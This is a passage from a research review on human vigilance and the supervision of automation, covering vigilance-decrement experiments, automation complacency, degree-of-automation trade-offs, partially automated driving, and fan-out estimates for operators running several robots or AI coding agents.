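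He tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone within short bursts of noise. In the successive task, they heard the same tone repeatedly and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and about one in 15 was a target. The session had three 15-minute blocks. After every sound, people chose one of four levels of confidence.

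Hits and false alarms both fell in all four groups, so each group became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness at the fast rate.

An example with invented counts shows how the calculation separates the two effects. Suppose two listeners each hear 450 sounds per block, 30 of them targets. In the first block, each detects 24 targets (80%) and gives 21 false alarms (5% of the 420 non-targets). The *z*-scores for these rates are 0.84 and −1.64, which give a *d′* of 2.5 and a criterion (*c*) of 0.4.

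| Listener | Hits out of 30 | False alarms out of 420 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, first block | 24 | 21 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Tone in noise, last block | 21 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Louder tone, last block | 18 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The first listener detects three fewer targets by the end but also gives fewer than half as many false alarms, as greater caution alone would produce. The second listener has also become more cautious, but caution doesn't explain all of the misses. Someone with a *d′* of 2.5 who gave 15 false alarms would still detect about 23 targets, and this listener detects 18. Lower sensitivity explains the difference. The drop in *d′* is realistic, since a 1977 review by John Swets put statistically significant declines at around 20%.

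Parasuraman's result may have a cause other than memory. Klein and Feltmate point out that a slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones around it, so the brain may have stopped responding fully to a repeated sound. A second experiment by Parasuraman counts somewhat against this explanation. People watched pairs of lights. Their sensitivity fell when both lights in the target pair were dimmer than usual, but not when only one was dimmer and they could compare it with its neighbour. Both kinds of target looked much like the ordinary pairs, so sensitivity should have fallen for both if the explanation were right.

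If memory load is the problem, designers could reduce it by showing the normal value beside each reading. But a 1995 analysis only partly supported Parasuraman's rule. Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority of them. Faster events steepened the decline in successive tasks when people judged qualities such as brightness or loudness, which fits the rule. For digits and other symbols, however, faster events steepened the decline in simultaneous tasks. Many supervisors spend their shifts reading numbers and text, so the rule may not fit their work.

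Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised a more serious objection in 2016. Modern watches are often so short or easy that people give almost no false alarms. Someone who starts with none can't give fewer, so growing caution reduces only the hits, which lowers the sensitivity calculated by the formula. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for other creatures, which led to more false alarms. Comparing only the responses to targets and these lures, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

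Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older research. The objection raised by Thomson and colleagues also applies less to Parasuraman's first experiment, because confidence ratings reveal differences between sounds even when people rarely give a firm yes. Klein and Feltmate accept that having few false alarms, or lapses of attention, can make sensitivity appear to fall, but they do not think this justifies concluding that real losses never happen. Greater caution about reporting a signal is better established than a loss of sensitivity. It is also more natural for a supervisor, who learns over hours of normal readings that an alarm is probably a mistake.

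### How hard watching is

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, gathered evidence against psychologists' long-held view that keeping watch is dull but undemanding. Some of that evidence came from the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. In earlier studies that the National Academies describe, people gave watches scores in the upper part of the scale, generally higher than those for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to these scores. Scores also rose when signals were harder to see or events came faster, so they reflected the demands of the task and not just people's dislike of spending an hour in a laboratory.

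Warm and colleagues also drew on studies that used ultrasound to track how fast blood moved through the large arteries that supply the brain. Blood flow slowed, mainly on the right side, as detection declined over the watch. It did not slow in people who looked at the same display with no task to do. Warm and colleagues took this as a sign that working at the task depletes mental resources. But blood flow might also slow because people are putting in less effort, and the measurements can't show which explanation is correct.

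People reported more distress and less engagement after a watch than before it. In one study, ratings of fatigue increased by 120% during a 40-minute watch. Hormone measurements support these reports. In a three-hour experiment in 1971, Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared people who pressed buttons, pulled levers and pushed pedals in response to signals with people who only watched for brighter lights. The stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose in both groups.

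This is good evidence that watching is tiring and unpleasant, but weaker evidence that overload causes the misses, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also tiring and frustrating. The near-zero correlation that Matthews and colleagues found between workload ratings and sensitivity further weakens the case for overload. The strain may matter to an employer even when detection does not decline. Warm and colleagues found in 1991 that whiffs of peppermint helped people detect more signals but did not lower their workload ratings or stress.

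### Watching the road from an automated car

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton made this kind of experiment more like real supervisory work. Their 2019 paper in *Human Factors* describes a simulated car that steered itself and held 60 miles per hour on a straight, foggy country road. Other cars stood at the intersections. A few stuck out about 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the automation could not detect these. The 60 licensed drivers did not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals and only had to press a button when they saw a dangerous car, according to Rice University's summary, *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

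Each car was visible for about a third of a second. A car appeared every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the others. For half of each group, the cars alternated predictably between left and right, and for the rest the side was random. About one car in 19 was dangerous. The drive lasted 40 minutes, but the researchers took away the drivers' watches and phones and did not tell them how long it would last.

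Rice University reports that even in the first ten minutes, the best group of drivers detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Drivers detected fewer when cars came faster and when they couldn't predict the side. Detection also fell over time, with nearly all of the drop between the first ten minutes and the second. From the first period to the last, it fell by 20% in the group with fast, unpredictable cars and by 6% in the group with slow, predictable ones.

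Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload causes the decline. Their results show that harder monitoring leads to more misses, but depletion theory also predicts a faster decline when monitoring is harder. The difference between 20% and 6% is consistent with this prediction, although the interaction was not statistically significant. With 15 drivers in each group, the study may have been too small to detect it.

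Training may also explain the early drop. During a four-minute practice drive, one car in ten was dangerous, nearly twice the rate in the main drive. Drivers may have started the main drive expecting too many hazards and pressed the button less as they learned the true rate. False alarms fell over the drive, which fits this explanation. In *The Watching*, Gawron (2019) describes earlier findings that newly trained operators' performance declined less when their training had included fewer signals.

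Greenlee and colleagues replied that a change in expectations could not explain why sensitivity also fell. However, they measured sensitivity with *A′*, an alternative to *d′*. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which McCarley and colleagues showed that *A′* falls as people move away from a neutral criterion, even if their true sensitivity stays the same. For the inspector in the first section, whose hit rate fell from 84% to 50% through reluctance alone, *d′* stays at 2.0 but *A′* drops from 0.91 to 0.86. The drivers also became more cautious, which could explain some or all of their apparent loss of sensitivity.

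Drivers rated their workload well above the midpoint of the NASA-TLX and reported more distress afterwards. Their detection differed reliably between the easy and hard conditions, but their ratings did not. If this holds on real roads, drivers may not notice when monitoring has become too hard for them.

The experiment had no group that drove by hand, so it can't show that automation caused the decline. *Mind the road* describes a simulator study that compared partially automated and manual driving. Neither time nor driving mode had a reliable overall effect on how fast people responded in a hazard detection task, but responses slowed slightly over time with partial automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving. *Underload on the Road*, a review of such studies, reports that people commonly respond to critical events more slowly in automated driving than in ordinary driving, and more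 slowly later in an automated drive. Evidence from real roads is harder to get. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task in four production cars, but described its accuracy in that setting as unproven.

### How far the results carry to real jobs

In his 2013 paper *In Search of Vigilance*, Peter Hancock developed his objection that experimenters create the decrement. He called the decrement iatrogenic, a word for illnesses that doctors cause. In his view, people watch well enough when they have their own reasons to look and can decide where and for how long. He argued that experimenters remove those reasons and that freedom, then record the resulting decline as a limit of the human mind.

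A 2014 experiment by Szalma, Schmidt, Teo and Hancock supports him. People looked for targets while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their detection did not decline. Greenlee and colleagues presented their results as a counterexample, since their drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene. The counterexample is limited because a stream of identical grey cars, each visible for a third of a second, is more like a laboratory display than a road.

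The history of the problem provides a better argument against Hancock. The airmen over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines before any psychologist tested them, and their work had an obvious purpose. In a study that the National Academies cite, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty also became slower to detect pop-up targets, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. But neither group chose when to watch or what to look at. Hancock may therefore be right about the cause, but that would not help supervisors much, because employers often impose the same conditions as experimenters.

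Real jobs also differ from the laboratory in ways that could make supervisors perform worse or better. Greenlee's drivers met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds, far more often than an automated system is likely to fail. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the experiment may understate the share of failures that real supervisors miss. But many supervisors also have more varied displays. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although people missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison, however, found that the performance of people with three displays declined from the first signal. Researchers have not fully explained the difference, so adding screens is not a dependable way to keep a supervisor alert.

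Experience helps to some extent. Gawron reports that newly trained operators decline much more than experienced ones, even though the novices seem more motivated. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline, while those doing a task that needed deliberate thought did. Such practice may be of little help in supervising automation, because it works for familiar signals, and a failure that the designers did not foresee will usually look unfamiliar.

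Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, which suggests that part of it comes from watchers losing track of what counts as a signal and how often to expect one. Gawron notes that feedback is hard to provide at work. An experimenter knows at once when a watcher misses a signal, but an employer relies on the watcher to detect failures and may not know when one is missed.

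Sharpe and Tyndall argue that none of this removes the underlying limit. They acknowledge research on elite soldiers and experienced meditators who sustain attention for unusually long periods, but regard it as evidence of better management of a limited capacity. They point to brain activity that fluctuates several times a second, and to lifeguards whose detection of drowning swimmers declines within ten minutes whatever their experience. This doesn't fully answer Hancock, because attention could fluctuate from moment to moment without getting worse over an hour. A claim about perfect attention is also of little use in estimating how many failures a control-room operator will miss.

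Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) make the case more cautiously in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*. They accept that laboratory findings do not always apply in the workplace, and that experience, feedback and task structure affect how much performance declines. They also cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes among military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguard workers.

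Effect sizes in that review, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70. This measure leaves out variation from other sources, including lasting differences between workers, so Sharpe and colleagues overstate the result when they take it to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. Partial eta squared also varies widely between studies, and was 0.15 for detection over time in Greenlee's experiment.

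Sharpe and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI tools in radiology, triage and intensive care, which can turn a clinician who looks for problems into one who waits for the software to make a mistake. They expect clinicians to disengage further as the software becomes more reliable. Laboratory experiments on long watches make this plausible, but few include a machine that does the job well most of the time and gives people a reason to trust it. Employers also can't tell from these experiments how long a shift supervising such software should last, and the field has no agreed limit on continuous monitoring.

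## Simulator experiments with unreliable automation and competing tasks

A supervisor usually oversees a machine that handles most problems correctly, while also doing other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) put 40 people in roughly that position, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer.

### Three tasks on one screen

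*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first of the two experiments, in which 24 people were given three tasks. Two were manual: they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they turned pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four engine gauges for temperature and pressure, and a computer program did most of that work.

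Gauge faults occurred sixteen times every ten minutes. During a fault, the gauge's pointer, which normally wavered slightly around the centre, wavered around a different point. If the program detected the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected the gauge in four seconds. If the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared.

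For some people, the program always detected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it always detected 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the program detected no faults.

The researchers expected people to become careless with a program whose reliability stayed constant and to stay more alert with one whose reliability kept changing. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

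The results supported this. The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but after that, people with the changing program caught more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate soon passed 80%, while people with a steady program caught about a third. The number of failures can't explain the gap, because before the final breakdown the steady programs left each person either 20 or 70 faults to find, an average of 45, and the changing program also left 45. The two groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the group with the changing program did not catch more faults by neglecting those tasks.

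An inattentive supervisor can cancel most of the benefit of a more reliable program. The 87.5% program catches 14 of 16 faults, and a person who catches a third of the other two brings the total to 14.7. The 56.25% program catches only nine, but a person who catches 80% of the other seven brings the total to 14.6. When the program broke down completely, people who were used to constant reliability began to catch more faults, but 20 minutes later they still caught fewer than people whose program had varied in reliability.

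In the second experiment, the other 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was steady. The first 24 people had also detected faults at a high rate during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. People missed most of the faults only when a program with steady reliability was monitoring the gauges and other work also needed their attention. The practice lasted ten minutes, so it is an imperfect comparison for two hours of work, but divided attention was clearly part of the cause.

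The people who only had to monitor gauges also did better than earlier experiments with long monitoring sessions would suggest. One likely reason is that each fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds, while the dangerous cars in Greenlee's driving experiment were visible for a third of a second.

A program that misses at least two faults every ten minutes is far less reliable than anything an airline would accept. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman published an experiment in which the automation failed only once. People were more likely to miss that failure when they also had the other tasks, and when it came late in the session. A single failure is closer to real supervision, because the supervisor has seen no earlier failures that would be a reminder to keep looking. But each participant has only one chance to detect a failure, so the experiment needs many participants to measure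 the detection rate with any precision.

### When looking less often makes sense

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency is a way of allocating attention, in which people shift it from the task a machine is handling to the tasks that nobody else will do. NASA's coders of aviation incident reports used to define complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which makes it sound like a flaw of character or mood. The experiments suggest a more ordinary explanation, because self-satisfied people should also have missed faults when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

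Giving other tasks priority over monitoring the automation can be sensible. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel management, though they also said that the program was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures are not enough to prove complacency, because even a perfectly rational supervisor with other work will miss some. Researchers would have to show that people checked the automation less often than they should have.

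In the experiment, each fault that the program missed lasted ten seconds. If one glance is enough to recognise a fault, someone who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds would catch them all, and someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about a third.

| State of the program | Faults left to the person in ten minutes | Glances that find a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 87.5% | 2 | 1 in 30 |
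| Catches 56.25% | 7 | 1 in 9 |
| Broken down | 16 | 1 in 4 |

With the best program, glancing at the gauges is worthwhile only if catching one fault matters more than the attention 30 glances take from the other tasks. Nobody told the participants how serious a missed fault would be, so no one can say exactly how often they should have looked.

Even so, people with the steady programs probably looked too seldom. They detected a similar share of faults whether the program missed two or seven in ten minutes, although a glance was more than three times as likely to reveal a missed fault with the worse program. These groups were very small, so a real difference may have gone undetected. People with the changing program caught far more faults without doing measurably worse at anything else, which suggests that extra glances took little away from the other tasks. The slow recovery after the breakdown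 is also hard to justify. Someone glancing every 30 seconds would have come across a fault within about two minutes, on average, and had another 18 minutes to start looking more often.

People who rarely check the machine also overestimate its reliability. Suppose a person sees every red light but catches only a third of the faults that the program misses. With the 56.25% program, that person sees nine successes and about two failures in ten minutes, and would put the program's reliability at 79%. This overestimate then seems to justify checking even less. One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time, which improved monitoring in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996).

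In real jobs, supervisors can reasonably look less often when failures are rare, when looking takes time from something important, and when a fault can still be corrected at the next look. A plant controller can leave a tank unchecked for 20 minutes if a leak would take an hour to do any harm. Looking less often is dangerous for the safety driver of a self-driving test car, who may have only a few seconds to react, as in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

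### Better routine work, worse recoveries

Automating one task usually helps people with the others. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had another 24 people do the same three tasks, and for most of them the computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target better when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they watched the gauges better when it handled either of the other tasks. Practice reduced these benefits. The researchers also planted small irregularities in the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked about them afterwards. People reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Some may have noticed an irregularity and then forgotten it.

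Christopher Wickens and colleagues call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine work should improve and workload should drop, but people should understand less of what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by each result, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 when it always goes with a lower one, and 0 when there is no tendency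 either way.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest, while the other two do not differ significantly. Tau is then 0.82. If none of the differences is significant, tau is 0. An average tau therefore measures how consistently the experiments find an effect in the same direction, and a manager can't use it to predict how much performance will change. The method also counts an experiment that was too small to detect an effect as evidence of no effect.

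The table gives the main averages. The last column is recalculated from the published *t* and the number of experiments.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau | Published *t* | Published *p* (one-tailed) | Recalculated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 4.027 | .0005 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | −2.176 | .031 | .031 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −.242 | −1.284 | .056 | .11 |
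| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | −1.809 | .049 | .050 |

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues reports the wrong *p* for workload. The 12 individual correlations do produce the published *t* of −1.284, but with 12 experiments that *t* gives a one-tailed *p* of about .11, twice the published value. The *t* also does not reach the table's critical value of −1.363, even though that value is for a lenient 10% significance level. Onnasch and colleagues called the workload trend weak, and two of the 12 experiments found that workload rose strongly with more automation. The meta-analysis is therefore poor evidence that a higher degree of automation makes work feel easier.

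The result for situation awareness is borderline significant, and it may not reflect awareness alone. Onnasch and colleagues included direct questions about the state of the system, but they also counted some errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. Someone who knew the state of the system could still make that error because they deferred to the automation.

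The main trade-off is between routine performance and manual performance after a failure. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of 16 experiments and got worse in one. Manual performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of nine, and the average effect was clearly below zero. The decline after failures fits Bainbridge's argument that automation takes away the practice and knowledge people need to take over. It may also occur because people look at the automated task less, and the meta-analysis can't separate the two explanations.

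Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the drawbacks of automation increase sharply. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. The correlation between this increase in automation and manual performance after a failure was −.90. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more familiar with the situation. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group that included Onnasch and Manzey. Designers should therefore treat the boundary between the two kinds of automation as a hypothesis.

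Onnasch and colleagues found that the benefits and risks of automation both seemed to rise with its degree. They therefore found no optimum at the medium degree that some earlier researchers had recommended as the best compromise. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor recovery from a failure would have serious consequences.

### Whether the pattern holds for professionals

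Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had recently learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that designers can learn little about power plants or cockpits from such results. Only four experiments included non-students, and in one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their field.

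In those four experiments, the average correlation between automation and routine performance was 0.05, compared with 0.66 in the other 12 that measured it. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no effect on it. These results don't show that professionals avoid the trade-off, because only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure. It found no effect of the degree of automation on any of its measures.

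Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that degrees of automation are a useful idea in complex workplaces. Several airlines' policies first ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels. The airlines dropped the levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many ways that have no single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. These examples are anecdotes, but they show a real limit of the meta-analysis, which could only include experiments whose conditions had a clear order. It could not rank a system that does a little at every stage against one that does all of the analysis and nothing else.

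In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of help from a computer. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not change as predicted, and neither did performance when something failed.

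The defenders replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues. Their best argument is that the computer system that helped the crews with their procedures worked correctly throughout, and the failure was a valve in the plant that would not close. A working system should make people better at dealing with faults, so a crew with more help had no reason to do worse. To test the trade-off, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system break down or recommend a wrong step.

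Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various plant measurements were at that moment. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it provided no comparison between routine work and failures. It had eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled the fault.

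The defenders' last point was that the operators' own ratings should count for more, since they showed a reliable trend towards feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation. This point is weaker, because people's ratings of their work often diverge from their performance, and operators may share the popular belief that automation makes people passive. The ratings give some support to the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that anyone would have recovered badly.

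Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that both very narrow and very broad definitions make models of human performance less useful, and they describe three aviation safety events that don't fit the narrow one. If a faulty sensor gives an autopilot the wrong airspeed, the software may do exactly what its designers intended while the aircraft slows dangerously. An engineer could say that the automation worked, but the pilots still have to notice the problem and take over. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have changed their own labels. In 2018, they listed task performance in a nuclear experiment as routine, and in 2020 they discussed task performance in what appears to be the same experiment as performance in a failure.

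The reply shows that the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect, but it does not supply the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens repeated that a higher degree of automation brings greater problems when it fails, but added that designers can reduce these problems by making the automation transparent, so that people can see what it is doing.

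### Partly automated driving

Drivers of partially automated cars supervise automation on real roads, usually with little training. The Society of Automotive Engineers rates driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

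The table gives the studies' results in standard deviations so that they can be compared even though the studies measured things differently. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive number means that the measure was higher with the automation on.

| Measure | Difference from manual driving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
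| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Supervising the car was on average about as demanding as driving it. But when studies gave drivers a side task in both modes, the drivers rated their workload 0.58 standard deviations lower with automation. Without a side task, their ratings hardly differed. This may be because automation frees some capacity that people notice only when another task needs it. Behavioural measures, mostly reaction times to a signal, suggested slightly higher workload under automation, a difference of 0.13. But slow reactions can come from underload as well as overload, so Vasta and Biondi advise against relying on reaction times alone.

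The workload literature also shows signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with no significant result are less likely to be published. The missing studies would probably pull the average even closer to zero, which strengthens the conclusion. The same bias makes the apparent increase for side tasks less trustworthy.

The clearest finding is that drivers looked less at the road and mirrors, by 0.62 standard deviations, and more at the instrument panel, by 0.66, and at other places off the road, by 0.40. The test for publication bias found no sign of it in these results. Part of the change may be good supervision, because drivers have to look at the panel to check what the automation is doing, but that would not explain the extra glances elsewhere off the road. These figures don't measure how many hazards the drivers missed, which depends on how long each glance lasted and what was happening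 on the road.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around and take up other activities to escape boredom, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level. This could explain why average workload does not fall when automation takes over most of the driving. It would also mean that drivers create some of the competing tasks that Parasuraman's experimenters had to assign. But most of these studies did not test this explanation, and a simpler possibility is that watching a car drive is itself hard work.

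A later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, one of the 41 studies, is relevant to that possibility. They compared people who supervised a simulated car with people who drove it by hand for 40 minutes, which their 2019 study had not done. Detection declined more during automated driving, although the two groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ.

The evidence on side tasks is harder to interpret. The large increase found in simulators comes from only three groups of people, who risked nothing by looking away. On real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant, but in many of those studies researchers sat in the car or restricted phone use, so drivers may have done fewer side tasks than they otherwise would. One study let people choose when to use the automation over six to eight weeks. They did fewer side tasks than when researchers told them which mode to use,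 perhaps because they could match the mode to the traffic.

Experience may matter more than any of these differences. In two studies, only drivers who already knew such systems did more side tasks when the automation was on. In another, only experienced users found supervising the automation less demanding than driving manually. People who buy these systems may already differ from other drivers, so the studies can't show that experience changed them. But if experience does change drivers, a one-hour test with new users will underestimate how much drivers look away after a year of owning the car.

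## Experiments with one person and several machines or AI agents

Drivers of partly automated cars supervise one machine, but other people supervise several, because a machine that works well on its own leaves its supervisor time to look after another. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Software developers who run several AI coding agents at once now face the same question.

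### Calculating fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) begins with how quickly a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. For example, a robot that can only drive straight makes good progress until it meets a tree and stops. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

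Suppose a coding agent works well for 12 minutes unattended, and its developer then spends 3 minutes reviewing the result and giving it a new job. The agent takes up 3 minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the developer's time, so five such agents would take up all of it. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The "plus one" is the agent the developer is currently dealing with. If an agent stops while the developer reviews its work, only four out of five agents are working at any time. A car has a fan-out of about 1 because its neglect time is close to zero.

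According to the formula, a longer neglect time or a shorter interaction time raises fan-out, but a change that lengthens one can also lengthen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that its supervisor gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next tree, but the robot usually gets less done. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how much time a robot's autonomy and controls leave for other tasks.

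Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a prediction of how many drones one operator can control must also include the time the drones spend waiting. In slides about the paper, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) distinguish the wait while the operator deals with other drones from the wait while the operator responds to a new situation. The second kind includes the time before the operator notices that a drone needs help. Adding the waits to the denominator gives

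fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If waiting and recovering context add two minutes to each visit to a coding agent, fan-out drops from 5 to 3.4 (12 / 5 + 1). The developer could supervise three agents with a little time to spare, but a fourth would cause delays.

In a simulation of several identical drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including wait times lowered an operator's predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators' loss of situation awareness. Capacity fell by 36% even under management by exception, in which the automation carries on unless the operator objects. Both percentages are a model's predictions, not observed failures by operators, but reductions of this size would lower a capacity of five machines to two or three.

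Time spent recovering context belongs in the denominator because it occupies the operator. Including time in a queue is harder to justify, because the operator is busy with another machine and the formula already includes that work. The length of the queue also depends on the number of machines, which the formula is meant to calculate.

### Uneven arrivals, hidden errors and fatigue

The simple formula assumes that machines need help at convenient intervals. The table instead uses a standard queueing model, in which agents still work for 12 minutes and need 3 minutes of review on average, but the actual times vary at random (following exponential distributions). The developer reviews one agent at a time, and an agent that needs review stops until the developer has finished reviewing it.

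| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Agents working, on average | Agents waiting in the queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 3.2 |

With five agents, the developer has nothing to review a fifth of the time, yet on average one agent is waiting. Going from five agents to eight adds 0.7 working agents and 2.2 waiting ones, and removes nearly all the developer's breaks.

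The formula is even less reliable when errors go unnoticed. If an agent misunderstands its job after two minutes and carries on for another ten, its neglect time is two minutes, but its developer may record 12. Careless checking makes the problem worse, because a developer who approves everything after a one-minute glance has a calculated fan-out of 13, the same as an exceptionally fast reviewer.

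Fatigue can also lower fan-out. A tired developer who needs four minutes for each review has a fan-out of 4 instead of 5. One who keeps up the pace by reading less still has a fan-out of 5 but misses more errors.

### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having people search a maze for ten targets with 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measuring how many robots were moving on average. Early participants were paid regardless of their results and often made little effort. Olsen and Wood then had groups of eight race for cash prizes, which produced much higher and more consistent averages.

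Of the three kinds of robot, one drove straight at its goal and stopped at any obstacle, one bounced off obstacles, and one planned a route around the obstacles it could see. The table gives the average number of robots that people kept moving.

| Type of robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze | Obstacles in 35%, with a display that required scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
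| Drives straight | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The same person could therefore keep between one and nine robots moving, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. A limit such as "five robots per operator" means little without those details.

To test the formula, Olsen and Wood estimated the effort each robot required by dividing the time it kept moving after each command by the fan-out. If the formula is right, the estimates should be the same for all three types of robot, because people controlled them in the same way. With the full display, the estimates were close and did not differ significantly, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in races among eight people. Having to scroll raised the estimates by 25% to 46%.

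In one exception, when the bouncing robots went five times faster, people kept only 1.6 of them moving instead of 4.4, and the estimated effort per robot fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute this to monitoring and context switching. A supervisor has to choose which robot to help, recall what it was doing, work out a solution and give the command. With more robots, choosing and recalling take longer. Interaction time therefore rises with the number of machines, so the simple formula overestimates the benefit of adding another. The switch costs and fading goals described earlier would produce this rise in interaction time.

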